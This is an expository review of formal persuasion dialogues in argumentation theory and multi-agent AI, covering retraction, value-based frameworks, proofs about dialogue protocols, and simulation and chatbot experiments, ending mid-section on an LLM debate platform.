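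Under Hamblin's earlier, simpler version of the rule, a player committed to both S and not-S must withdraw one of them on demand. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates this with a person who tells a questioner that they never answer questions. The questioner asks whether that was an answer to the question, and the person says yes. When the questioner points out the conflict, the person retreats to "Well, sometimes."

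Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, proposes a move called "but then" that leads a party to a contradiction by stages. For example, one speaker predicts a lasting tax cut. The other replies, "But then there will be a budget deficit," and the first agrees. The other adds, "But then Brussels will impose a fine," and the first agrees again. Finally, the other says, "But then no money will be left for a lasting tax cut." Because the first speaker granted the earlier steps, he has to grant this one too, and so he refutes his own prediction.

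By saying "but then", the questioner commits herself only to the view that the other party is committed to the next step. Socrates likewise did not have to believe what he got others to say. The hearer has the burden of proof, and must accept the consequence or argue that the rule behind it does not apply. In Caminada's second version of the dialogue, the speaker takes the second option, replying that France and Germany also run deficits and that the European Union is unlikely to enforce a rule against its dominant members. This undercuts the step from deficit to fine, so he can keep his prediction. Mackenzie's "resolve" does not allow this reply, because it works only with rules that have no exceptions.

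A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one, however it comes to light. In the earlier example, the witness said that he is a student, that the day fell in the summer holiday, and that the suspect was at home with him. The prosecutor suggested that all students are away during that holiday. Any three of these four statements imply that the fourth is false. The prosecutor wants the alibi rejected, but the witness could just as consistently answer that some students stay in town, or that he misremembered the date. Prakken does not analyse the example this way, but this follows from the logic alone.

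*Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* (Krabbe, 1990) discusses an example of Walton's that has the same structure. A committed socialist, tired of postal strikes, argues that private enterprise should take over the Post Office. A friend objects that socialists do not want private enterprise to run state functions. The socialist may withdraw the proposal or modify his socialism, but the contradiction does not show which he should do.

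A contradiction does not discredit everything a person has said. Krabbe cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called it a fallacy to suppose that every part of an inconsistent position must be false. In one of Krabbe's examples, Sue accuses Bill of leaving a greasy spot on her book. Bill answers that he never borrowed the book, that the spot was already there, and that he returned it spotless. The three answers cannot all be true, but any one of them would clear him if he could prove it.

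Sometimes nobody can tell which belief to drop. Someone who writes a long, learned book believes every statement in it, yet admits in the preface that at least one of them must be wrong, since people make mistakes. The book and its preface together are inconsistent. Krabbe thinks that the writer's position is weak, since an opponent could refute it, but that holding a refutable position is not unreasonable.

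An agent therefore needs some basis other than the contradiction for choosing which statement to retract. If its premises are ranked, it can retract a lower-ranked one. In the dialogue rules that Krabbe developed with Walton, the choice depends partly on what else the player would lose, since retracting a reason also removes the argument that used it and any reasons given in its support. Krabbe wants retraction to carry a small penalty so that players cannot withdraw commitments on a whim. But a player who minimises the penalty will retract whatever its own case needs least, and there is no reason to expect that to be the false statement.

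### What the list leaves out

In ordinary deductive logic, these three ways are close to a complete list. Adding premises never removes a conclusion, so an agent can gain a conclusion only by gaining a fact or a rule, and lose one only by giving up a fact or a rule. Atkinson and colleagues do not give this argument.

Even there, an agent may give up a claim without any inconsistency. In the shortest of Krabbe's 1999 dialogues, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this dispute as properly resolved. Olga supplied no fact or rule and exposed no contradiction. Her question alone seems to have made Peter notice that he had no good reason for his claim.

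With defeasible rules, a new fact can also remove a conclusion, as Jan's testimony did in the London dispute. This can happen even when the earlier beliefs were consistent and true. A new rule can do the same, as Harry's rule about students does. The first two entries on the list cover only facts and rules that let the opponent deduce the claim, so they omit facts and rules that block a deduction.

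This changes what the success condition means. In deductive logic, if some of the proponent's beliefs are enough to convince the opponent, so are all of them together. This is not always true with defeasible rules, so a proponent that could win by disclosing part of what it knows might lose by disclosing everything.

The difference between supplying a fact and supplying a rule is less clear in ordinary conversation, because people leave out parts of their arguments. Logicians call such an incomplete argument an *enthymeme*. When Paul says that his car is safe since it has an airbag, he states a fact. If Olga already believes that cars with airbags are usually safe, she needs only that fact. If she doesn't, she has to guess the rule from his argument, so the same words supply both. Similarly, Harry tells Jane that the restaurant serves Thai food, that a colleague called the food very good,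 and that Thai food is healthy, with lots of vegetables in it. He never says that the colleague is trustworthy or that food with vegetables is healthy in general, so Jane has to fill in these two of the argument's five items herself.

The reply to an argument can show whether the fact or the rule was missing. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter argues that the skating weather will hold because the almanac says so, and Olga answers, "So what?" She concedes that the almanac says so but challenges the unstated premise that the almanac is right. If she had asked whether the almanac really says so, she would have challenged the fact instead. Peter reminds her that she has always said she trusted the almanac completely, and she concedes that too. She already held the rule that had seemed to be missing.

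A hearer can also fill the gap with the wrong premise. Andreas Xydis, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022), provides moves for correcting this. A party can ask the other, "What did you think I meant by that?", and then confirm or correct the answer. Xydis proves that in a dialogue with such moves, each incomplete argument has the same standing as its speaker's intended complete argument would have in a Dung graph. The proof assumes that the parties are honest about what they meant, challenge only each other's incomplete arguments and extend only their own, and continue until they have made every available move, a condition few real conversations would meet.

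A more serious omission is the opponent who already holds every premise but has not drawn the conclusion. This is the normal case in mathematics, where a proof may give a reader who accepts the axioms no new fact or rule of inference and still change the reader's mind. *Agreeing to Differ* (Bench-Capon, 2002) includes this case among the reasons why rational people disagree. One party may lack a crucial piece of information, may have all the information but be unable to draw the required inference, or may refuse to accept what the other has demonstrated, though Bench-Capon doubts that a party who refuses is rational. Supplying facts and rules addresses only the lack of information.

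The success condition treats every agent as if it saw everything that follows from its beliefs, so if O ⊢ c holds at the outset, there is nothing to persuade the opponent of. Mackenzie's immediate consequence is more realistic, and his "resolve" can directly address a conclusion that a player has not drawn. If a player who is committed to p and to "if p then q" asks why q, the demand to resolve adds no information but makes the player put those two commitments together. A series of "but then" moves can do the same over a longer chain of inferences, if the hearer already accepts the rules involved. Caminada thinks that hearers often do, for instance when two lawyers are bound by the same legal principles.

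Exposing an inconsistency is a special case of this, although Atkinson and colleagues do not present it as one. An agent that saw all the consequences of its beliefs would not need anyone to show it that they conflict. Including this method on the list therefore assumes that the agent's reasoning is limited, while the success condition assumes that it is unlimited.

People can hold inconsistent positions without noticing. Krabbe's 1990 paper mentions a village barber who shaves exactly those inhabitants who do not shave themselves. The description sounds harmless, but it implies that the barber shaves himself if and only if he does not. The logician Gottlob Frege published a system for the foundations of arithmetic before Bertrand Russell showed that it was inconsistent. No mechanical test for consistency can exist for predicate logic and richer languages, so Krabbe concludes that a protocol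 cannot forbid inconsistent positions in general. It can forbid explicit inconsistencies and give the parties the means to expose the others.

A fuller list would also include showing an agent what already follows from its beliefs. This would matter most for agents that reason less well than those trying to persuade them, which may include the judge in an AI debate.

### When the parties want different things

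After discussing restaurants, Jane, George and Harry agree on where to eat, but each still wants what they wanted before. Harry has only shown that the Thai Palace meets the others' conditions. Atkinson and colleagues describe learning a cab fare as mere information sharing. They think persuasion is necessary because each person has their own idea of what makes a restaurant acceptable.

Taken literally, their success condition would let Harry take a shortcut. His belief base includes his personal rule that a restaurant is acceptable if it serves Thai food. If Jane added that rule to her beliefs, along with the fact that the Thai Palace serves Thai food, she could derive that it is acceptable from two items instead of five. But she has no reason to adopt Harry's tastes. Atkinson and colleagues hold that cooperative and sincere agents should adopt a rule about a matter of fact when they learn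 of it, but may refuse a rule about what to want. The formula would therefore need to restrict Δ to facts and factual rules, which it does not do as written.

Facts can still change a preference that rests on them. Somebody who chooses French food because it is healthy may stop doing so on learning that it is not so healthy. Somebody who insists on quick service because the conference restarts in an hour can drop that demand on learning that the lunch break lasts two hours. Other preferences don't rest on facts in this way. A person who recommends Indian food because it is spicy will not convince someone with a delicate digestion, even if they both agree that it is spicy.

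Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation frameworks* represent disagreements of this kind. They extend Dung's graphs so that each argument promotes a value and each audience ranks the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For example, academics argue that British universities need more money to maintain standards, and the government replies that this would mean raising taxes. The academics recognise the objection but don't find it decisive, because they rank standards higher, so the two sides can disagree without either being irrational.

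A slightly larger example, which Bench-Capon takes from the legal literature, involves two diabetics. An accident that was not Hal's fault leaves him without insulin. On the verge of a coma, he hurries to Carla's house, finds her out, and takes some of her supply. Four arguments bear on the case:

- A: Hal was justified, because a person may use another's property to save their own life. (Life)
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. (Property)
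- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. (Property)
- D: If Hal were too poor to pay, he should still be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die of poverty. Since he need not pay if he is poor, he need not pay if he is rich. (Life)

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Bench-Capon gives the result for an audience that ranks life above property. The result for the opposite ranking follows from the same definitions.

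| | Life ranked higher | Property ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| B's attack on A | Fails | Succeeds |
| C's attack on B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| D's attack on C | Succeeds | Fails |
| Accepted arguments | A, B, D | A, C, D |

"Succeeds" here means only that the ranking does not block the attack. For the audience that ranks property first, B could defeat A, but C defeats B, so A is still accepted. Both audiences accept that Hal was justified, but they disagree about C, and so about whether he owes Carla anything.

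None of the methods of persuasion listed so far can settle that question. Both audiences know the same facts and the same four arguments, and they agree on which arguments attack which. Each ranking is consistent, and each audience has drawn every conclusion its ranking allows. One could give them reasons to rank the values differently, but Atkinson and colleagues point out that an agent is always free to reject such reasons.

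Adding an argument can also end agreement across rankings. Bench-Capon considers an argument, F, that Hal endangered Carla's life by taking her insulin. F promotes life and attacks A. C also attacks F, since Carla's life is not in danger if Hal properly compensates her. But C's attack on F fails for an audience that ranks life first, so F defeats A and that audience concludes that Hal was not justified.

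The new argument also gives the proponent a way to persuade an opponent that denies Hal was justified but insists that he should pay compensation. To defend C against D, the opponent has to rank property above life. On that ranking, C defeats both B and F, which leaves nothing to defeat A, so the opponent must accept that Hal was justified. This works only if the opponent has a position of its own to defend. In Bench-Capon's basic game, the opponent only challenges the claim and may choose any ranking that defeats it, so the proponent can succeed only with a claim that is acceptable on every ranking.

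## What has been proved about these dialogues

A designer may want to know in advance that a dialogue between two agents will end and that its result will reflect what the agents know. Prakken wrote in 2006 that researchers had mostly defined persuasion protocols and hardly studied their properties. The main exception was a group in Toulouse and Liverpool, which proved such properties by making strong assumptions about what agents believe and how they reason.

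### Does the dialogue end?

The simplest way to keep a dialogue going forever is to keep asking why. Wilma claims p and Bob asks why. Wilma answers q, Bob asks why q, Wilma answers r, and so on. Paul could have stalled like this in the car dialogue, because the relevance rule allows it.

The loop stops if Wilma runs out of premises. Prakken notes that one can generally prove termination only if the rules make agents take their premises from their belief bases or from the agreed context. This condition isn't sufficient by itself, but if the belief bases are also finite and repeating a move ends the dialogue, the agents can make only finitely many moves.

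Parsons and colleagues prove termination by tracing the moves their persuasion protocol allows. Agent A claims p. Agent B accepts p if it can. If it can't, it claims not-p if it can support that, and otherwise challenges p by asking why. A must answer a challenge by stating all the premises of its argument, and B responds to each premise in turn by the same rules. Suppose A's premises are a and "if a then p". If B challenges a, A can answer only with a itself, because it has nothing further to offer. B still cannot accept a, so its only move is to challenge a again, which ends the dialogue.

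Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud's first paper on these protocols, *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (2002), shows only that the dialogues end. The 2003 version also bounds their length. In this protocol, agent B examines each premise at most once, so the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger of the two belief bases. Merely counting the possible moves would give an exponential bound, because an agent with n beliefs could in principle assert 2ⁿ different sets of premises.

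The drawback is that these dialogues allow only a very limited form of persuasion. If B has a stronger argument against p, the dialogue ends before A can question the grounds of that argument. Parsons and colleagues call this forced ending rather unnatural. They also point out that their agents can persuade each other only with new information. An agent that learns from a book that Henry Kissinger helped to prolong the Vietnam War can conclude that he was a bad man. But an agent that already knew this, and thought his record as a statesman outweighed it, cannot change how it weighs the two.

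In a later paper, *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge remove the first restriction. They consider protocols in which an agent can start a new persuasion dialogue about any premise of an argument. A can then attack the argument that B used against it, B can attack A's reply, and the nesting has no fixed limit. The agents can continue as long as they have something new to say, so the dialogue still ends if their belief bases are finite.

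### What an agent may claim and accept

In the Toulouse-Liverpool protocols, what an agent may say also depends on what it believes. Its assertion attitude determines what it may claim, and its acceptance attitude determines what it may accept from the other agent.

| To claim p | To accept p | The agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Credulous | An argument for p |
| Careful | Cautious | An argument for p, and no stronger argument for not-p |
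| Thoughtful | Skeptical | An argument for p that is in the grounded extension |

As before, an argument is a classical proof from consistent premises, which can include the other agent's commitments. Every premise must be necessary to the proof. The agents rank their beliefs, and an argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranked premise. An argument can attack another argument's premises, but the attack fails if the attacked argument is stronger.

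A confident agent may claim everything that a careful or thoughtful one may, but careful and thoughtful agents may each claim some things that the other may not. In the London dispute, suppose Jan's testimony is stronger than the sighting, and the evidence of Jan's motive to lie is stronger than both. A careful agent could not claim that John was in London, because it has a stronger argument that he was not. A thoughtful agent could, because the evidence of the motive defeats that argument. Suppose instead that nobody reports seeing John elsewhere, but good evidence shows that the person who reported the sighting was never in Holland Park. The careful agent may still claim that John was in London, since it has no argument that he was not, but the thoughtful agent may not.

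Parsons and colleagues say that one agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something that it would not accept itself. An agent that is skeptical but confident can do this, because it may claim things that fail its own test for acceptance. A credulous listener is easy to mislead, since it accepts any claim that comes with an argument, even when it has a stronger argument for the opposite. Parsons and colleagues therefore favour agents that apply the same test to what they say and what they hear. They prove two results about such agents:

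- If both agents are careful and cautious, one can convince the other of p only if neither has a stronger argument for not-p.
- If both are thoughtful and skeptical, one can convince the other of p only if p is acceptable to both of them after the dialogue.

Both proofs follow almost directly from the definitions, which require the speaker to pass its own test before making the claim and the listener to pass its own before accepting it.

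They also conclude that a skeptical but confident speaker cannot mislead a skeptical listener, which seems wrong to me. Suppose the speaker believes p but believes not-p more strongly, and the listener has no beliefs about either. The speaker has an argument for p, so it may claim p, although it would not accept p itself. The listener finds nothing against p and accepts it. The proof treats the listener as if it could weigh both agents' arguments, but the listener can weigh only its own and those it can build with what the speaker has said.

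### How much reasoning the attitudes require

The stricter attitudes also require more computation. The next table gives the complexity results that Parsons and colleagues proved for agents reasoning in ordinary propositional logic.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Do the agent's beliefs imply h, ignoring any contradictions among them? | co-NP-complete |
| Does the agent have an argument for h, with consistent premises? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
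| Does a given argument need all its premises? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does some other argument attack it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it free of attackers? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that one can check quickly. Here, the proof is a situation in which all the beliefs are true and h is false. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and those in Π₂ᵖ are their complements. The complete problems of each class are its hardest members, and most theorists believe that those of Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are harder than anything in co-NP.

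Looking for an argument for h fits the Σ₂ᵖ form because the agent must choose a consistent set of its beliefs and check that h is true in every situation where those beliefs are all true. To show that the task is as hard as any in its class, Parsons and colleagues translate a known hard problem into it. A small example of that problem is whether some value of x makes the formula "(x or y) and (x or not-y)" true whatever the value of y. After translation, the question is whether an agent with the two beliefs "x is true" and "x is false" has an argument for the formula. The agent's premises must be consistent, so it can use only one of these beliefs, and choosing one sets the value of x. "x is true" implies the formula whatever y is, so the agent has an argument. The same translation works with more variables, but the number of choices doubles with each one.

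A confident or credulous agent has to find one argument. A thoughtful or skeptical agent must also look for arguments that attack it, arguments that attack those, and so on, which is even harder. Parsons and colleagues conclude that a direct implementation would be intractable in the worst case. They suggest less expressive languages, such as Horn clauses, a restricted form of if-then rule in which checking whether a conclusion follows takes only polynomial time. Without such a restriction, a designer with little computing time might prefer confident and credulous agents, even though they mislead and believe most easily.

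### Does the outcome match what the agents jointly know?

Ideally, when two agents agree on a claim, their combined information supports it. Prakken reports that Parsons and McBurney proved this for one protocol in 2003. Under that protocol, if a dialogue ends with both parties committed to the topic, the topic follows defeasibly from their joint belief bases. But the result does not carry over to the protocols described above, even if both agents are thoughtful and skeptical. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) gives a counterexample in symbols, and the following story has the same logical form.

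A courier claims that a parcel will arrive tomorrow. Between them, the courier and the customer have four beliefs, and they rank the last two above the first two:

- the parcel left today (the courier);
- if it left today, it will arrive tomorrow (the courier);
- the bridge is closed (the courier);
- if the bridge is closed, the parcel will not arrive tomorrow (the customer).

When the customer asks why, the courier cites the first two beliefs. The customer has no argument against them and accepts the claim. But the last two beliefs together imply that the parcel will not arrive, and they outrank the others, so the agents have agreed on a claim they would reject if they pooled their information.

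Neither agent lied or hid anything. The courier did not know that the bridge mattered, and the customer did not know that it was closed. Neither could have objected alone, because the objection needs a premise from each. The agents would therefore have to share beliefs that seem irrelevant to the question, as well as complete arguments.

The order in which an agent presents its arguments can also change the result. In another example from the same paper, agent F can argue from a to c through either b or f, while agent G has rules by which b and f exclude each other. If F argues through b, G accepts c. If F first argues through f, G gets the material to attack both arguments, and arguing through b afterwards no longer helps.

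Parsons and colleagues point out that one can welcome or regret these results. Those who want agents with rhetorical skill will be glad that clever tactics can affect the result, while those who think of a protocol as an economist thinks of an auction will want the result to depend on what the participants know, not on the order of their moves. The second view seems right for checking facts.

The order of moves provably doesn't affect the outcome if the agents accept exactly the claims that their pooled beliefs make acceptable. The pool is the same however the conversation goes, and no remaining argument could overturn the result. The agents could achieve this by stating everything they believe, but that would waste time on irrelevant matters. Stating only what bears on the topic would be better, but an agent may not be able to tell what does.

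Cooperative agents can miss a conclusion, too. In the simplest inquiry protocol, two agents take turns adding one step to a proof of p. Suppose G believes "if q then p" and "if r then p", and H believes r. Together they can prove p. But Parsons and colleagues show that if G begins with "if q then p", the inquiry fails because H has nothing to add about q. It can also fail when one agent knows two consecutive steps, because that agent has to wait for the other to supply the second. Their improved protocol solves both problems by letting agents state all the rules that apply at a given point and pass when they have none. It can still miss a proof, because an agent that knows the crucial step may not get a chance to state it while the other is pursuing a different line of reasoning.

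Giving agents more freedom to argue can also make their agreements less stable. Under the nested protocols, two agents can exchange positions. At first F accepts p and G accepts not-p, but F persuades G of p. G then mentions a fact t that, as far as G knows, has nothing to do with p. F already had the other parts of an argument against p, and t completes it. F gives up p, while G still accepts it. Parsons and colleagues show that this cannot happen in a simpler dialogue, where the agents argue first about p and then about not-p, without nesting. Once F has persuaded G of p in such a dialogue, G no longer has the acceptable argument for not-p that it would need to persuade F.

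### Does the right side win on what has been said?

Since the players may not know what bears on the topic, a weaker standard is to compare the winner with what the dialogue record supports. Prakken applied this standard in 2005 to the framework in which each move is in or out. He calls an argument defended if every challenge to its premises has an answer and its speaker has retracted no part of it in reply to a challenge. His theorem covers finite dialogues in which nobody has surrendered on any point and the players have made every counterargument that the premises on record allow. In such a dialogue, the proponent is ahead exactly when the record contains an argument for the topic that is in the grounded extension calculated from the premises of the defended arguments.

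The proof turns the dialogue into a game of argument and counterargument. If the proponent is ahead, each of the opponent's attacks has at least one reply that is "in". Taking one such reply to each attack gives a tree in which the proponent answers every attack and every branch ends with an argument by the proponent. Logicians already knew that such a tree exists exactly when the argument at its root is in the grounded extension. The theorem therefore justifies using the moves to determine the winner.

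Both conditions are necessary. A player can lose a winning position by conceding too soon. A player can also overlook an argument, such as one that combines premises from two of the other side's arguments. If the opponent overlooks such an argument, the proponent stays ahead even though the record no longer supports the claim. The theorem also assumes that an attack still succeeds when either side adds support for its premises. This excludes systems that compare arguments by their weakest premise, such as the Toulouse-Liverpool group's, so one can't simply combine the two sets of results.

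Prakken also asks whether a player who ought to win on the record can still do so if both sides may from then on use only arguments from the defended premises. The answer can be no if the rules require players to keep their commitments consistent. Suppose the proponent has supported the same premise first with s and later, after a challenge, with something else. The opponent then argues from not-s. The proponent has a good reply, but it grants not-s, which contradicts his earlier commitment to s. The relevance rule forbids him to go back and retract s, because the argument from s no longer affects who is ahead, so he loses even though the record supports him.

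Even when the theorem applies, it concerns only the information the players have disclosed. The courier's claim counts as successfully defended because no player mentions the bridge.

### What exhaustive exchange adds

In *An inquiry dialogue system*, Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter (2009) prove that their system is sound and complete relative to what one agent would conclude from the union of the two agents' belief bases. Soundness means that the agents reach only those conclusions, and completeness means that they can reach all of them. The agents reason with defeasible rules and hold two kinds of inquiry dialogue. In one, they build an argument together, each supplying facts and rules that the other lacks. In the other, they build a tree of arguments and counterarguments to find out whether a claim survives.

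The difference is in how the agents choose their moves. Most protocols list the legal moves and leave the choice to the agent. Black and Hunter add a strategy that selects exactly one legal move at each point and has the agents put forward everything they have that is relevant to the question. The dialogue ends when neither has anything to add. By then the record contains every belief that could affect the answer, so reasoning from it gives the same result as reasoning from the agents' pooled beliefs. In the parcel example, an exhaustive search for objections would bring up the customer's rule about the bridge, and the courier would then say that the bridge is closed.

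Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni (2014), in *A general framework for sound assumption-based argumentation dialogues*, use a logic in which arguments rest on assumptions and can be attacked by proving the contrary of one of them. They prove that if a dialogue succeeds under their dialogue rules, its claim is acceptable in one of the senses that Dung defined, given the rules and assumptions disclosed in the dialogue. Like Prakken's theorem, this result applies only to what the agents disclosed. Extending it to their joint knowledge again requires that they disclose everything relevant and make nothing up.

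In deductive logic, new premises never remove a conclusion, so exhaustive exchange would matter only for completeness. With defeasible rules, new premises can remove a conclusion, so soundness also depends on exhaustive exchange. Honesty matters because an invented premise can add a conclusion that the pooled beliefs don't support. Even agents that are honest and exchange everything may reach a false conclusion if their pooled beliefs are false.

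### Persuading by leaving something out

A persuader may not want to disclose everything. *Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon, 2012) distinguishes *open persuasion*, in which the persuader must tell the whole truth, from *partial persuasion*, in which it may withhold information but not lie. The difference matters a lot when, for example, a seller knows that a flat faces a courtyard and that builders will be working there all year, and the buyer believes that flats facing a courtyard are normally quiet but that a flat next to building work is not.

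1. The buyer asks what the seller can say about noise.
2. The seller answers that the flat faces the courtyard.
3. The buyer concludes that the flat is quiet.

The seller's only statement is true. Let F be the function in Dung's definition of the grounded extension, let A be the buyer's argument from the courtyard that the flat is quiet, and let D be the argument from the building work that it is not. D uses a strict rule and a fact that nobody disputes, so it defeats A and nothing defeats D. The buyer knows only A, so F(∅) = {A} and the buyer accepts that the flat is quiet. In the pool, F(∅) = {D}, so the accepted conclusion is that the flat is not quiet.

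Unlike in the parcel example, the seller may know what the builders mean for the buyer. The attitudes still don't prevent the buyer from being misled. A thoughtful seller who shares the buyer's rule about building work is not allowed to claim that the flat is quiet, but it never makes that claim. It states a fact that passes every test in the table of attitudes, and the buyer concludes that the flat is quiet. A record of the dialogue would contain no false statement, no contradiction and no unanswered challenge.

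The buyer could protect itself by asking about building work. A seller in partial persuasion may decline to answer but must not deny the work, and a refusal might make the buyer suspicious. This helps only if the buyer thinks to ask. Open persuasion doesn't depend on the buyer asking, but somebody has to make sure the seller follows the rules, and the dialogue record alone can't show whether it did.

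### Which question to ask first

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon prove that, when criteria have different weights, asking about them in descending order of weight minimises the expected number of steps.

Their Burger World example, with weights of 6, 2, 1 and 2 (11 in total), illustrates the effect. Suppose, to simplify, that a restaurant is acceptable if the criteria it meets outweigh those it fails, and that the questioner stops as soon as the remaining answers cannot change the result.

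| Order of questions | Weight still unasked after each question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2, 6, 2, 1 | 9, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 6, 1 | 9, 7, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 2, 6 | 10, 8, 6, 0 | 4 |

The first criterion outweighs the other three combined, by 6 to 5, so its answer always determines the outcome. Asking about the criteria in a random order would take 2.5 questions on average.

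The following argument proves the general result for this simplified problem, provided that all criteria are equally likely to be met and the answers are independent. Compare two questioners who have asked the same questions except for one. The first asked about a criterion of weight w, and the second about a heavier one of weight v. Let s be the score from their shared questions, counting criteria met as positive and criteria failed as negative, and let R be the weight of the criteria that neither has asked about. If the second questioner is still undecided after a yes, then

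|s + v| ≤ R + w.

The first questioner's score after a yes differs from this one by v − w, so

|s + w| ≤ |s + v| + (v − w) ≤ R + v,

and the first questioner is undecided too. The same holds after a no, with minus signs in place of the plus signs before v and w in the scores. Replacing a lighter question with a heavier one therefore never makes it more likely that the questioner has to continue, and asking the heaviest first is best at every stage.

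The assumption about likelihood matters. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 2, so that any two matching answers settle the result. If the two lighter criteria are almost certain to be met and the heaviest is met half the time, asking about the lighter ones first nearly always takes two questions, while starting with the heaviest takes about 2.5 on average.

In either case, the questioner can safely stop early because the weights limit how much the remaining answers can change the result. A buyer who reasons with defeasible rules has no such limit, since the builders would still make the flat noisy however many good things the seller had truthfully said about the courtyard.

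## Experiments with agents and people who argue under fixed rules

The proofs describe agents that follow the rules and draw every inference their logic allows. They do not show how much arguing helps in ordinary cases, or what happens when people and language models take part. Researchers have studied these questions by simulating simple agents and by having people and language models debate under formal rules.

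### Simulated agents choosing what to do

Three simulation studies use deliberation dialogues, in which agents with a shared goal look for an action they can all accept. Such choices have no true answer, so the studies measure agreement and satisfaction.

*An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black and Bentley, 2011) tests a system in which each argument states that an action promotes or demotes some value. Each agent ranks the values, as in Bench-Capon's frameworks, and finds an action agreeable if it accepts at least one argument for it. *Arguing from similar positions* (Murphy, Black and Luck, 2016) illustrates the same system with a trip to the park, where talking helps two agents agree. A cyclist knows only that cycling promotes well-being, and a driver knows only that driving promotes timeliness, so at first no action is agreeable to both. The cyclist then states her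 argument. The driver ranks well-being above timeliness, so he agrees to cycle, and she confirms.

The cyclist never hears the argument for driving. If she cares more about timeliness, that argument would have made her reject cycling. Black and Bentley therefore score an outcome 3 if both agents would find it agreeable after pooling all their arguments, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would, while failure to agree scores 0. The bicycle trip scores 2.

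Black and Bentley generated random sets of arguments about two to ten actions and two to ten values, and gave each agent half of each set. They ran about 1.8 million dialogues and compared them with a simpler method, in which the agents say nothing and choose an action that both already find agreeable. Up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, while the silent method failed more than half the time and scored better than dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions, however, the two methods tied more often than dialogue won.

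The silent method is a weak baseline because its agents learn nothing from each other. The scoring also favors dialogues, since any agreement scores higher than none. But even among cases that ended in agreement, a larger share scored 3 with dialogues than with the silent method.

Murphy and colleagues then ran about 5.5 million dialogues in which they varied how many arguments the agents shared at the start. Agents that shared more arguments agreed less often. With ten actions and ten values, the correlation between similarity and the rate of agreement was −0.96. Agents with identical arguments have nothing new to tell each other, so they cannot reach agreement unless some action is agreeable to both at the start.

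Part of this correlation comes from the design. The more arguments two agents share, the more each of them knows, and an agent that knows every possible argument accepts no action, because it can counter each claim that an action promotes a value with the claim that the action demotes that value. But the correlation remains among agents that know the same number of arguments. With ten values, agents with identical arguments agreed up to nearly 50 percentage points less often than agents with entirely different ones. Murphy and colleagues measured only whether the agents agreed. More agreement is not always an improvement, because agents can agree on something that their pooled information rules out, as the parcel example showed.

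In *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012) compared agents that argued about proposals with agents that could only make or reject them. Arguments could rebut, undercut or undermine each other. In 1,000 generated scenarios, the arguing agents made more moves (about 26, against 14), but their outcomes had about twice the total utility (10 against 5). Agents that did not argue often rejected every proposal, which left them with a utility of zero.

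Kok and colleagues also tried agents that proposed every option they knew and never rejected any. They expected these agents to do worse than the arguing ones, but both groups did about equally well. Much of the benefit of arguing may therefore have come from preventing the agents from rejecting everything. Kok and colleagues reply that arguing also produces a record of which proposals were clearly wrong, but they leave finding a use for it to later research.

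### Choosing arguments to suit a person

Simulated agents always follow their logic in deciding what to accept, but people may not. *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued with British adults about whether universities should stop charging tuition fees of £9,000 a year. The chatbot always argued against the participant's view. Participants chose counterarguments from a menu, and the chatbot chose its replies from a Dung-style graph of arguments and attacks.

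One version of the chatbot picked at random among the arguments that attacked something the participant had just said. The other tried to choose arguments the participant would believe and care about. To build it, the researchers asked groups of 80 people how strongly they believed each argument, and asked others which concerns each argument touched on, such as fairness or student debt. They had 110 more people rank these concerns, and trained a model to predict a person's ranking from personality and background. Before each reply, this version simulated 1,000 possible continuations of the conversation.

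Participants rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after talking to the chatbot.

| | Tailored arguments | Random counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's side | 52% | 49% |
| Moved away from it | 41% | 37% |

*Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* concludes that tailoring probably helped, because only the tailored chatbot changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This does not follow, since two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. Here the averages differ by only 0.023 on a six-point scale, and the two groups' opinions after the conversations did not differ significantly.

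The experiment also tested how well Dung's theory predicts what people accept. In many conversations, the chatbot countered every argument the participant made. Its arguments then belong to the grounded extension of the conversation's graph, so a participant who reasoned as the theory prescribes would have accepted its view. Opinions in these conversations moved by an average of 0.165 with the tailored chatbot and 0.203 with the random one, so countering every argument did not mean persuading the participant. People may have had objections that the menu did not offer, or may not have thought the chatbot's replies defeated their arguments.

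### From sentences to moves

A menu avoids having to work out what a person means, but it limits what they can say. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) let people and language models write freely. Their platform, PERSUASIO, then translates each sentence into one of the six moves in Prakken's 2006 review.

The debaters discussed government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in Britain. In each debate, one took a left-wing position and the other a right-wing one. Each could write up to five sentences per turn. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw.

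A language model labels each sentence, with the two preceding turns as context. In debates with people, GPT-4o labeled the human side's sentences. The sentences in the next table are invented, but the labels and effects follow PERSUASIO's rules.

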